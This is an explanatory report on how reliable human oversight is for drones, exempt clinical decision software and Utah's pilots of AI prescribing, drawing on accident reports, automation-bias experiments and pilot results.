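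The discrepancy matters because the FAA has very little experience of flights without observers. McNabb reports that fewer than 763 of the more than 44,000 flights beyond line of sight in BEYOND had no observer. Two related programs logged about 80,000 more flights, all with observers. Over 99% of all these flights therefore had an observer, so their safety record is weak evidence about a pilot working alone. Even 763 collision-free flights without observers would show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate for such flights is below about one in 250.

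The true number may be higher if the operator was right about its own flights. Two participants accounted for 95% of BEYOND's flights beyond line of sight. If the operator was one of them and its account is correct, the FAA would have far more experience with unobserved flights than its database shows.

The FAA agreed to all seven of the audit's recommendations and planned to carry them out by May 31, 2026. They included putting all the flight data into one searchable repository, creating a better process for validating it, and finding a way to add participants to BEYOND. The U.S. Department of Transportation has since opened the program to new participants, which will broaden the data but won't make the entries on observers more reliable.

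### The Orlando drone show

An accident in Florida shows what intervention can involve when one pilot is in charge of several hundred drones. On December 21, 2024, Sky Elements was flying a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando under a Part 107 waiver. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* reconstructs the accident, partly from the pilot's account.

The crew had laid out 500 drones on a small peninsula. About five were not accepting the launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had the whole fleet connected about five minutes before the show. They then rebooted the fleet, removed the two drones that did not show green, and started the countdown.

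The drones did not rise in even layers. The crew had never sent them the file with their final flight paths, and the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees. As the drones moved to form their first picture, some collided and fell, and one flew toward the audience. A drone hit a child in the face and chest, seriously injuring the child.

A 7-degree rotation shifts a drone by about 12 meters if it is 100 meters from the center of the show. The rotation also moved the geofence, a software boundary that limits where the drones can go, too close to the audience. The crew had set that boundary to 5 meters instead of the company's standard 1 meter, which reduced the safety area further.

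After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and their telemetry and considered pausing the show. Pausing took several steps, and the pilot would then have needed to recover hundreds of airborne drones along their designated paths. The pilot decided it was safer to let the show continue, and the rest of the fleet finished and landed without further incident.

That may well have been the right decision, but it means the control on which the waiver depended was not much use in the emergency. Nobody can steer nearly 500 drones individually, so the pilot can realistically only command the whole fleet, and a command that takes several steps is poorly suited to stopping collisions that unfold in seconds. The pilot could have done far more before takeoff. The crew was then relying on a display that showed green although the flight paths were missing, and the audience expected the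 show to start within minutes.

The FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver within days, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *FAA announces suspension restricting drone company after holiday show mishap*, and later suspended a pilot's license over the show. The company proposed more setup time, extra training, and an on-call system in which the chief pilot or a deputy verifies that the crew has completed every step. This check should help if the senior pilot examines the files directly, but a senior pilot who sees only the same green display as the crew would probably approve the launch too.

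An inspector could test the crew by planting an error before a rehearsal without an audience, such as a missing launch file or a show rotated by a few degrees, and checking whether they notice it before the countdown ends. In a second rehearsal, the inspector could measure how long it takes to pause the show in midair.

### How many drones one person can supervise

Light shows are an extreme case because the drones all follow one plan. A delivery company's drones fly separate routes and develop separate problems, so a supervisor has to understand each problem before acting.

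Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain measured the limits of this kind of supervision in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise simulated missiles that flew themselves. Each participant monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them to urgent new targets while handling secondary tasks. Participants with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation.

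The researchers suggested that the share of time a person is busy predicts the decline better than the number of vehicles does, with a threshold at about 70%. A regulator could use this threshold to work out how many drones one person can supervise. A supervisor would reach 70% with 14 drones if each needed a minute of attention every 20 minutes, or with 84 if each needed a minute every two hours. As with remote assistants for driverless cars, the average workload has to be low enough to leave capacity for times when many drones need help at once.

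The experiment is less informative about very reliable drones. Its participants had plenty to do, whereas someone supervising 84 drones that almost never need help may find it hard to stay vigilant. A regulator that set the ratio only by workload could approve a job too dull to do well. The participants were also redirecting missiles, which is more demanding than approving a delivery drone's detour, so the figure of 16 should not be applied to civilian fleets.

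### The proposal to replace the pilot

The FAA wants to stop handling these flights through individual waivers. On August 7, 2025, it published a proposed Part 108, which would set general rules for routine flights beyond line of sight. The rule was still not final on December 3, 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final version had been under White House review since July 10 and that the statutory deadline was December 7. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its content was not public when the FAA submitted it. The 2025 proposal is therefore the best guide to the rule's requirements, though the final text may differ.

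Companies would operate under either a permit, for smaller and less risky operations, or a certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight. No remote pilot would be in command. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes new oversight roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety of the company's flights, and flight coordinators would oversee individual flights and intervene where necessary and possible.

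Neither role would need a pilot certificate. DroneXL's *new faa drone rules part 108 explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that certification does not fit the aircraft and flying it has in mind. DroneXL expects the flights to be primarily autonomous, with very little or no involvement from the person supervising them.

The proposed flight coordinator role describes the work more accurately than the current rules do. A remote pilot with a waiver is nominally flying an aircraft that often flies itself. A flight coordinator would be closer to a person on call, and the proposal relies more on the drone to avoid other aircraft. It also makes the company responsible for staffing, which is sensible because a coordinator who has too many drones cannot fix that alone.

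Under Part 108, the FAA would lose one of the few human qualifications it can check independently. A pilot certificate is weak evidence that a pilot is paying attention, but the FAA issues it and can suspend it, as it did after Orlando. The FAA would instead rely more on the company's own judgment that its staff are competent, and on flight, maintenance and training records that the company would have to keep and show to inspectors.

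Those records would be much more useful if they also covered each intervention, including how quickly the coordinator responded and how many other drones they were supervising at the time.

The proposal would also change right-of-way rules. Drones must now yield to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, Ryan explains, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in some circumstances. There would be exceptions around airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

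In effect, the pilot of a crop duster without a transmitter would become a human fallback for the drone. The pilot seems poorly suited to this role, because a small drone is hard to see from a cockpit and someone flying that low has other things to look at. The duty would give pilots a reason to buy a transmitter, which would make their aircraft much easier for drones to avoid. Until they do, the rule would rely on pilots who probably won't notice the drone in time. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026, so it may have revised them.

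The inspector general's auditors thought the data from BEYOND had limited use for rulemaking, although the U.S. Department of Transportation credits the program with producing critical safety data for the new rule. Nearly all of the data came from flights that had, at least on paper, the observers that Part 108 is meant to make unnecessary.

### Europe's graded evidence

The European Union requires more evidence from drone operators when a flight is riskier. Most flights beyond line of sight fall into its "specific" category, where an operator usually needs an authorization based on a risk assessment. The standard method scores the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and combines the two scores into one of six levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for crew training, crew fitness and display design, and stronger proof that the operator meets them. At the lowest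 levels the operator can largely declare that its crew is trained, while at the highest an independent party must approve the training syllabus and verify the crew's competence. An American applicant must also satisfy the FAA that the flight is safe, but Part 107 has no comparable scale for how much proof a claim about the crew needs. Even in Europe, these checks cover competence at the start, and an authority would still need inspections or flight records to learn whether a competent pilot was watching during a routine flight.

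## Clinical software exempt from review because a clinician can check it

A drone operator needs the FAA's permission to fly out of sight, but a company that sells software for advising doctors may not need any regulator's permission if a health professional can check the advice.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016, Congress narrowed the legal definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act. It removed, among other things, some "clinical decision support", a term for programs that do anything from reminding a doctor about a vaccination to ranking cancer drugs.

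### The four criteria

The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how it reads the law. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns of repeated measurements from a sensor.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, clinical guidelines and published studies.
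3. It supports or recommends decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, and its user is a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

Small differences in data can determine whether software is exempt. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyzes those readings is a device. The users must also be health professionals, a group the FDA defines broadly to include nurses, pharmacists, social workers and technologists as well as doctors. Software that gives the same recommendations to patients remains a device.

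The requirement for independent review is the fallback condition, and it depends on the developer's intent. Software can meet it if a professional could inspect the basis for a recommendation, even if every user accepts every recommendation without doing so.

### A cancer tool inside the exemption and a depression tool outside it

In one of the FDA's examples, an exempt program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It shows the doctor which facts about the patient it used and how it selected the studies. It also provides the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study, and identifies those that best match the patient. The decision is not urgent, so a doctor who doubts the top-ranked drug could look up the main study, discover that it enrolled only much younger patients, and choose something else.

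The other program ranks treatments for depression, also from a database of clinical studies. It too discloses the patient facts it used, and the decision is again not urgent. But the FDA considers it a device because it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

The developer of the depression program could probably make it exempt by adding the missing reports and matches, without improving the ranking's accuracy or showing that doctors read the reports.

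Urgency can also rule out the exemption. An alarm that warns of sepsis or a stroke counts as a device, partly because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the warning.

### How the FDA read the law in 2022

After drafts in 2017 and 2019, FDA issued its first final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), in September 2022. FDA relied heavily on the concept of automation bias, reasoning that professionals are more likely to accept a recommendation uncritically if the software offers only one or if they have to act quickly. It therefore classified a program as a device if it named a single treatment, calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease or supported an urgent decision.

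FDA staff explained this reading at a webinar the following month, transcribed as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). One of their examples of a device was a program that picks a specific chemotherapy drug based on a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results. They also confirmed that software built on deep neural networks could qualify for the exemption if it gave the user enough information.

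The meaning of independent review is less clear for a neural network than for a guideline, which a doctor can compare with a patient's chart line by line. Much of the available "basis" for a neural network's output is a description of the training data and the results of validation studies. This information helps a doctor judge whether the software generally suits patients like the one being treated, but it may not show why the software went wrong in a particular case.

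Critics argued that the FDA had gone beyond the law. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* pointed out that the statute's only test on this point is whether software supports or provides recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the current chairman of the Senate health committee among those who thought the guidance held back innovation. The critics had a good point about single recommendations, since one recommendation is still a recommendation. Their case against the limit on urgent decisions was weaker, because a doctor who has no time to look at the basis for a recommendation can't review it independently.

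### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. In September, the agency's page for the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), still listed the January version as final. The main changes are as follows.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a single recommendation | A device | Still a device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
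| Scores for a patient's risk of a disease | A device | The FDA will leave some longer-term scores alone |
| Urgent decisions | A device | A device |
| Explanation of the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |
| Causes of automation bias | Single recommendations and urgency | Urgency |

Slides from a March webinar, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), describe software that gives a single recommendation as failing the legal criterion on recommendations, but the FDA chooses not to pursue it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that this lets the agency change its mind later. They also found it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

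One program the FDA will now leave unregulated recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. The developer has to judge, at least initially, whether only one option is clinically appropriate. But that is one of the main things a doctor would want to check. If the software wrongly rules out a second antibiotic, the doctor sees only one name and has to think of the other without being prompted.

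In its 2026 guidance, the FDA dropped the statement that single recommendations may increase automation bias. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes what the agency kept, because its only citation on the bias is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by Mary Cummings, who later ran the experiment on supervising missiles. That is thin support, but the FDA could have cited several newer experiments on clinicians, which mostly strengthen its concern.

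The less detailed explanations may be an improvement, because a busy doctor is more likely to read half a page than a technical report. The FDA now recommends putting the most relevant information first and not overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. They are more concerned about risk scores, which could endanger patients if developers have not validated them properly.

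Neither version deals with workload. The FDA considers how urgent the patient's condition is, and in its examples of exempt software it expects the professional to have enough time and training. But a doctor can be short of time even when no patient's condition is urgent. If a doctor sees 24 patients a day, receives two recommendations for each and needs two minutes to review the basis for each recommendation, checking them all would take 96 minutes a day. The doctor would probably check only the surprising ones and miss a mistake that looked plausible.

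### Who checks that clinicians check

Developers decide for themselves whether their software is exempt. They can ask the FDA for an opinion by email or through a formal request, but they do not have to. If they conclude that it is exempt, they can sell it without submitting an application, test results or a notice that it exists.

The guidance comes closest to requesting evidence about users where it says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. A good test would show whether typical users can find and understand the evidence. But the developer does not have to send the results to the agency, and a volunteer who knows they are being watched will probably read more carefully than a doctor at the end of a clinic.

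The FDA does not supervise the clinicians either. When a participant in the 2022 webinar asked where doctors could get training in using such software, an official replied that the agency "does not regulate the practice of medicine." State medical boards and malpractice courts hold doctors responsible, but usually after a complaint or an injury. A physician who reviews an AI prescription in one of Utah's pilots, or a doctor who signs an insurance denial, at least leaves a record of the decision, while a doctor who follows an exempt program's advice does not have to record having looked at the basis for it.

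Congress requires the health department to report every two years on the risks and benefits of exempt software. FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) drew on interviews, published research, adverse event reports and public comments, and found more benefits than risks. That is mildly reassuring, but the report covers five broad categories of software, including billing systems and fitness apps. The adverse event reports are also likely to miss errors that doctors didn't notice, much as takeover reports miss errors that test drivers didn't notice.

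The health secretary can bring a type of software back under device regulation by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but someone first has to collect the evidence for that finding.

### What clinicians did with wrong advice

The best evidence on whether clinicians catch errors comes from experiments in which researchers planted the errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

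| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that a qualified professional with the image in view and plenty of time can still follow bad advice. It can't establish whether the system would do harm overall, because a real system would rarely be wrong as often as 30% of the time.

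A second experiment came closer to testing the idea behind the exemption, because it gave some clinicians an explanation to review. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose fictional patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, favor pneumonia in anyone over 80. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

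Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with the heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with the heat maps. The heat-map explanations therefore recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with an uncertainty range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

If those figures held in practice, the model without explanations would stop being useful once about one in five predictions was biased. The heat maps should have warned an attentive reader, since they showed that the biased model relied on irrelevant parts of the image. But a heat map is a rather poor explanation, and a doctor might do better with a link to a clinical study. The experiment is good evidence that providing some basis for a prediction isn't enough, but weaker evidence about the best explanations.

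In the third experiment from 2023, Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to diagnose torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, with and without AI (*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*). Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI, a result that is easy to misread. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites this figure as an example of human oversight failing.

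However, AI also raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Over 8,000 diagnoses, that means about 1,020 errors without AI and 290 with it, and about 130 of those 290 were due to automation bias. Although the clinicians were a poor safeguard against the system's mistakes, patients would have been much better off with the system.

All three experiments used medical images, so software of this kind would be a device and would not qualify for the exemption. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a more recent trial that used written cases, which are closer to what exempt software handles. Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six cases to diagnose. Both groups could consult advice from ChatGPT, which was free of errors for one group and contained deliberate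 errors in three of the six cases for the other.

The doctors given the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The advice was correct in three of the six cases. If it made no difference in those, it lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training reduced the loss, but it clearly didn't eliminate it.

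The researchers planted the trial's errors themselves to measure how doctors respond to a plausible mistake. It therefore matters less that the model, GPT-4o, is now well out of date and that newer models make fewer mistakes. A better model could also make doctors less suspicious when a mistake occurs.

### Trials in which clinicians did better

Other trials measured whether clinicians do better overall with AI, even counting its errors, and several found that they do. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues had 92 doctors decide how to manage five patients described in writing. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual reference materials. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so they were probably not just copying its answers.

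Doctors can also err by ignoring good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier trial by many of the same researchers, had 50 doctors diagnose written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% of those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that the fallback works, since doctors might be rejecting correct recommendations.

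Results from real clinics are more persuasive. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that reviewed their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who examined a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI took part in the study, which is a reason for some caution.

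The tool in Nairobi reverses the usual roles. The clinician decides first and the software looks for errors, so the clinician already has a decision to compare the advice with. Automation bias is still possible, since a clinician may assume a treatment is right because the tool flagged nothing, but this seems better than showing a single recommendation to someone who hasn't yet formed an opinion.

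Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening was even larger, though it also tested software that analyzes images. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. These results are compatible with the mammography experiment, because radiologists may be bad at catching a system's errors and still find more cancers with it if the errors are rare enough.

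The trials support the claim that clinicians with good software often make better decisions, but not that a clinician will catch the mistakes of bad software. The law relies on something close to this second claim when it lets software skip review, so the claim needs separate evidence. An unvalidated program gets the same exemption as an excellent one if both developers disclose enough and meet the other criteria.

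### Low-risk tools and generative AI

The case for some exemption is still strong. Much of the software it covers is simple, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a patient with diabetes is due for a blood test. A doctor can check this advice in seconds against a source most of the profession accepts. Reviewing every such program before sale would cost a lot, delay useful warnings and probably catch few errors. Small developers and hospitals might also stop updating their tools if each change needed approval.

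The argument that a clinician can check the software gets weaker as the software gets more capable. A drug interaction warning relies on one fact that the doctor can look up. A treatment plan may combine a dozen facts about the patient with thousands of studies, so checking it properly could take about as long as writing one. The FDA will now allow some programs that draft such plans without review, as long as a professional is supposed to check and finalize the plans.

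This problem is most acute with generative AI, because it can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong recommendation. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI on August 18, 2026, but its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, emphasizes that the paper changes no policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It leaves open which generative AI programs are devices, and formal policy could be months or years away.

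For now, developers mostly decide for themselves whether their software is exempt. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so any generative AI tools that doctors use operate outside device review.

Commenters on the paper disagree considerably about the clinician's role. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to keep software that does not legally count as a device out of the new framework, and warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for how the tools perform, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers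 have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, but their argument raises doubts about an exemption that depends on clinicians being able to evaluate each recommendation.

Hospitals could learn a lot about whether doctors independently review the software's recommendations without waiting for the FDA. The software could log how often doctors open the evidence behind a recommendation and how long they spend on it. If almost nobody opens it, doctors aren't reviewing the recommendations independently. But opening a study doesn't prove that the doctor understood it.

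A seeded test would be more informative. A hospital could add fictional patients to its doctors' training sessions, include errors in the recommendations for some of them, and count how many errors the doctors reject. With 60 doctors and one planted error each per month, it would have 720 results in a year, enough to estimate the share of errors doctors catch to within about four percentage points. The test should also include correct recommendations, so that a doctor who rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score.

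## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing under physician review

Utah is testing AI systems that decide whether to renew a patient's prescription or start a new one, whereas exempt clinical software only advises the professional who decides. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah waives its own rules for the companies behind these systems on condition that physicians check every prescription at first and a sample later.

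### How Utah waives its rules for one company

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the program works. The office, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign an agreement that waives a state rule for a named company for up to 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions. The agency that regulates the field must also sign, and for prescribing that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement covers one product and one set of tasks, and every law it does not name still applies. The office can end an agreement at any time, for any reason.

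Utah signed its first prescribing agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company with an AI health chatbot, although the published version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The service opened in January 2026. Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The original list of 191 drugs includes blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

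A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system also looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a national prescribing network. It passes complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The waiver also covers the physicians named on renewals. The division will not discipline a Doctronic physician for relying on the AI if the physician is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This protection will matter most in the later stages, when a renewal can carry the name of a physician who has never seen it. It is hard to reconcile with the office's public statement that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Patients can still sue, and the company must either insure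 itself against the AI's mistakes or carry malpractice cover for them, which gives it a financial reason to be careful.

Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription. The service opened on October 5, 2026, with prices from $4.99 a month. The AI may prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin or azelaic acid. "Hard stops" in the software block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Nolla's 12-month term began only when the service opened, whereas more than two months of Doctronic's term had passed before it saw a patient.

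### Three stages of review

Both pilots relax physician review in three stages. The Nolla column is based on Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, at first for 250 patients in total and now for 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients |
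| 2 | Physicians review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | A physician reviews every decision afterwards, up to the 500th patient |
| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | A physician checks a weekly sample |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes pilots like Nolla's slightly differently. It says two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the last stage consists of monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. With monthly rather than weekly checks, a fault that appears just after an audit could go unexamined for four weeks instead of one.

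Doctronic's reviewers are the company's own physicians. The office calls Nolla's reviewers independent but does not explain whether they are independent of Nolla or only of each other. Employment matters because a company needs its physicians to agree with its AI before it can move to the next stage. The agreement rate rises if the AI improves or if the physicians become more lenient.

The conditions for advancing vary. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company will measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score. The office decides when to let the pilot advance. A pilot like Nolla's needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". For a third pilot, which addresses a shortage of mental health care, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 cases and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

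At every stage, Doctronic sends the office a monthly report with the number of renewals the AI approved and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The report also includes a random selection of redacted cases. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but it may not learn of some harms. For example, a patient who bleeds on a blood thinner will probably go to a hospital, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic.

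Nolla files monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on agreement rates, hard stops, referrals to physicians and complaints. The office also has outside auditors examine anonymized decision logs and test the software's limits.

The pilots differ most in what happens after something goes wrong. A pilot like Nolla's must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, which pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to a physician. Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic return. If the company breaks its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. The office could also cancel the pilot, but might hesitate to do so over a moderate problem.

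### The first five months of renewals

About three months after the launch, the office said on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team that attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

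In May, the state published fuller results covering the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They also judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

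Physicians questioned the AI's approval in about six of every 100 requests and thought the AI was too cautious in about nine. These figures are encouraging for the human fallback because they suggest that reviewers were not rubber-stamping everything. Like the takeover reports for test cars, they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

The results also include a higher figure of 97%, which is the share of all recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only cases in which the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the rate. If both physicians had needed to approve, as the state describes for Nolla, agreement could not have exceeded 91%. That would fall below Nolla's 95% threshold, and even 97% would fall below the 98% threshold in the mental health pilot.

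Doctronic has also advertised a figure of 99.2%, which Fortune (2026) reports as the share of cases in which the system matches human clinicians' decisions. According to the company's proposal to the state, the figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Doctronic's founders helped write the study, which did not measure prescription renewals.

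### What medical bodies objected to

The state's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had gone live. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued in their letter that a physician must reassess the patient for every refill, since people who keep refilling without assessment can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

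The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that physicians would stay involved throughout (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*).

The state's reply is a good answer for the first stage, but the stronger objections concern the later stages. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in such pilots. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes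 commentary by the legal scholar Michelle Mello, who was concerned that a company could change its tool significantly after the state had accepted it.

Critics have also questioned who supervises the program. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the five people overseeing it were AI specialists and none was a doctor. The state has since begun sending new proposals to a working group of the medical board before approval, and the office has started an independent review of Doctronic's results. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

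The state has not rushed Doctronic's pilot, which was still in its first stage seven months after launch. The original agreement expired in October 2026, and the office had apparently not announced an extension by early December.

### What a run of clean reviews proves

Suppose physicians review Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no errors. The AI's error rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a system with that rate would make no errors in 100 cases about 5% of the time. After 500 reviews with no errors, this upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

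Both limits assume that the physicians catch every error. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases and physicians catch a share *c* of its errors, the chance that they flag nothing in *n* cases is

(1 − *c* × *e*)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on the error rate of roughly 3 ÷ (*c* × *n*). The table shows this limit after a run of reviews in which nobody flagged an error.

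| Clean reviews | Physicians catch every error | They catch half | They catch a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 1.2% |

A catch rate of one fifth is plausible, given how automation bias affected the least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. If Nolla's physicians did no better, 500 clean reviews would provide only as much evidence as 100 clean reviews by physicians who caught every error.

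John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. At an error rate of 0.6%, an AI that renewed 100,000 prescriptions would get 600 wrong. Many of those errors might be harmless, such as renewing an allergy pill the patient no longer needs, so the state would also need to know how serious the errors were.

With a threshold of 95% agreement, the AI can still advance after physicians reject five of 100 prescriptions. An AI whose prescriptions should be rejected 7% of the time would pass a 100-prescription test about 29% of the time, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

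The evidence is weaker still because it is spread across many drugs. If each of Doctronic's first 250 patients had renewed one prescription, the 191 drugs would have averaged little more than one renewal each. The state's switch to 250 prescriptions per group of drugs is an improvement, since a good record on antihistamines is little evidence of how the system will handle blood thinners. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the drug list, physicians will have to approve about 2,250 renewals before all of them can advance.

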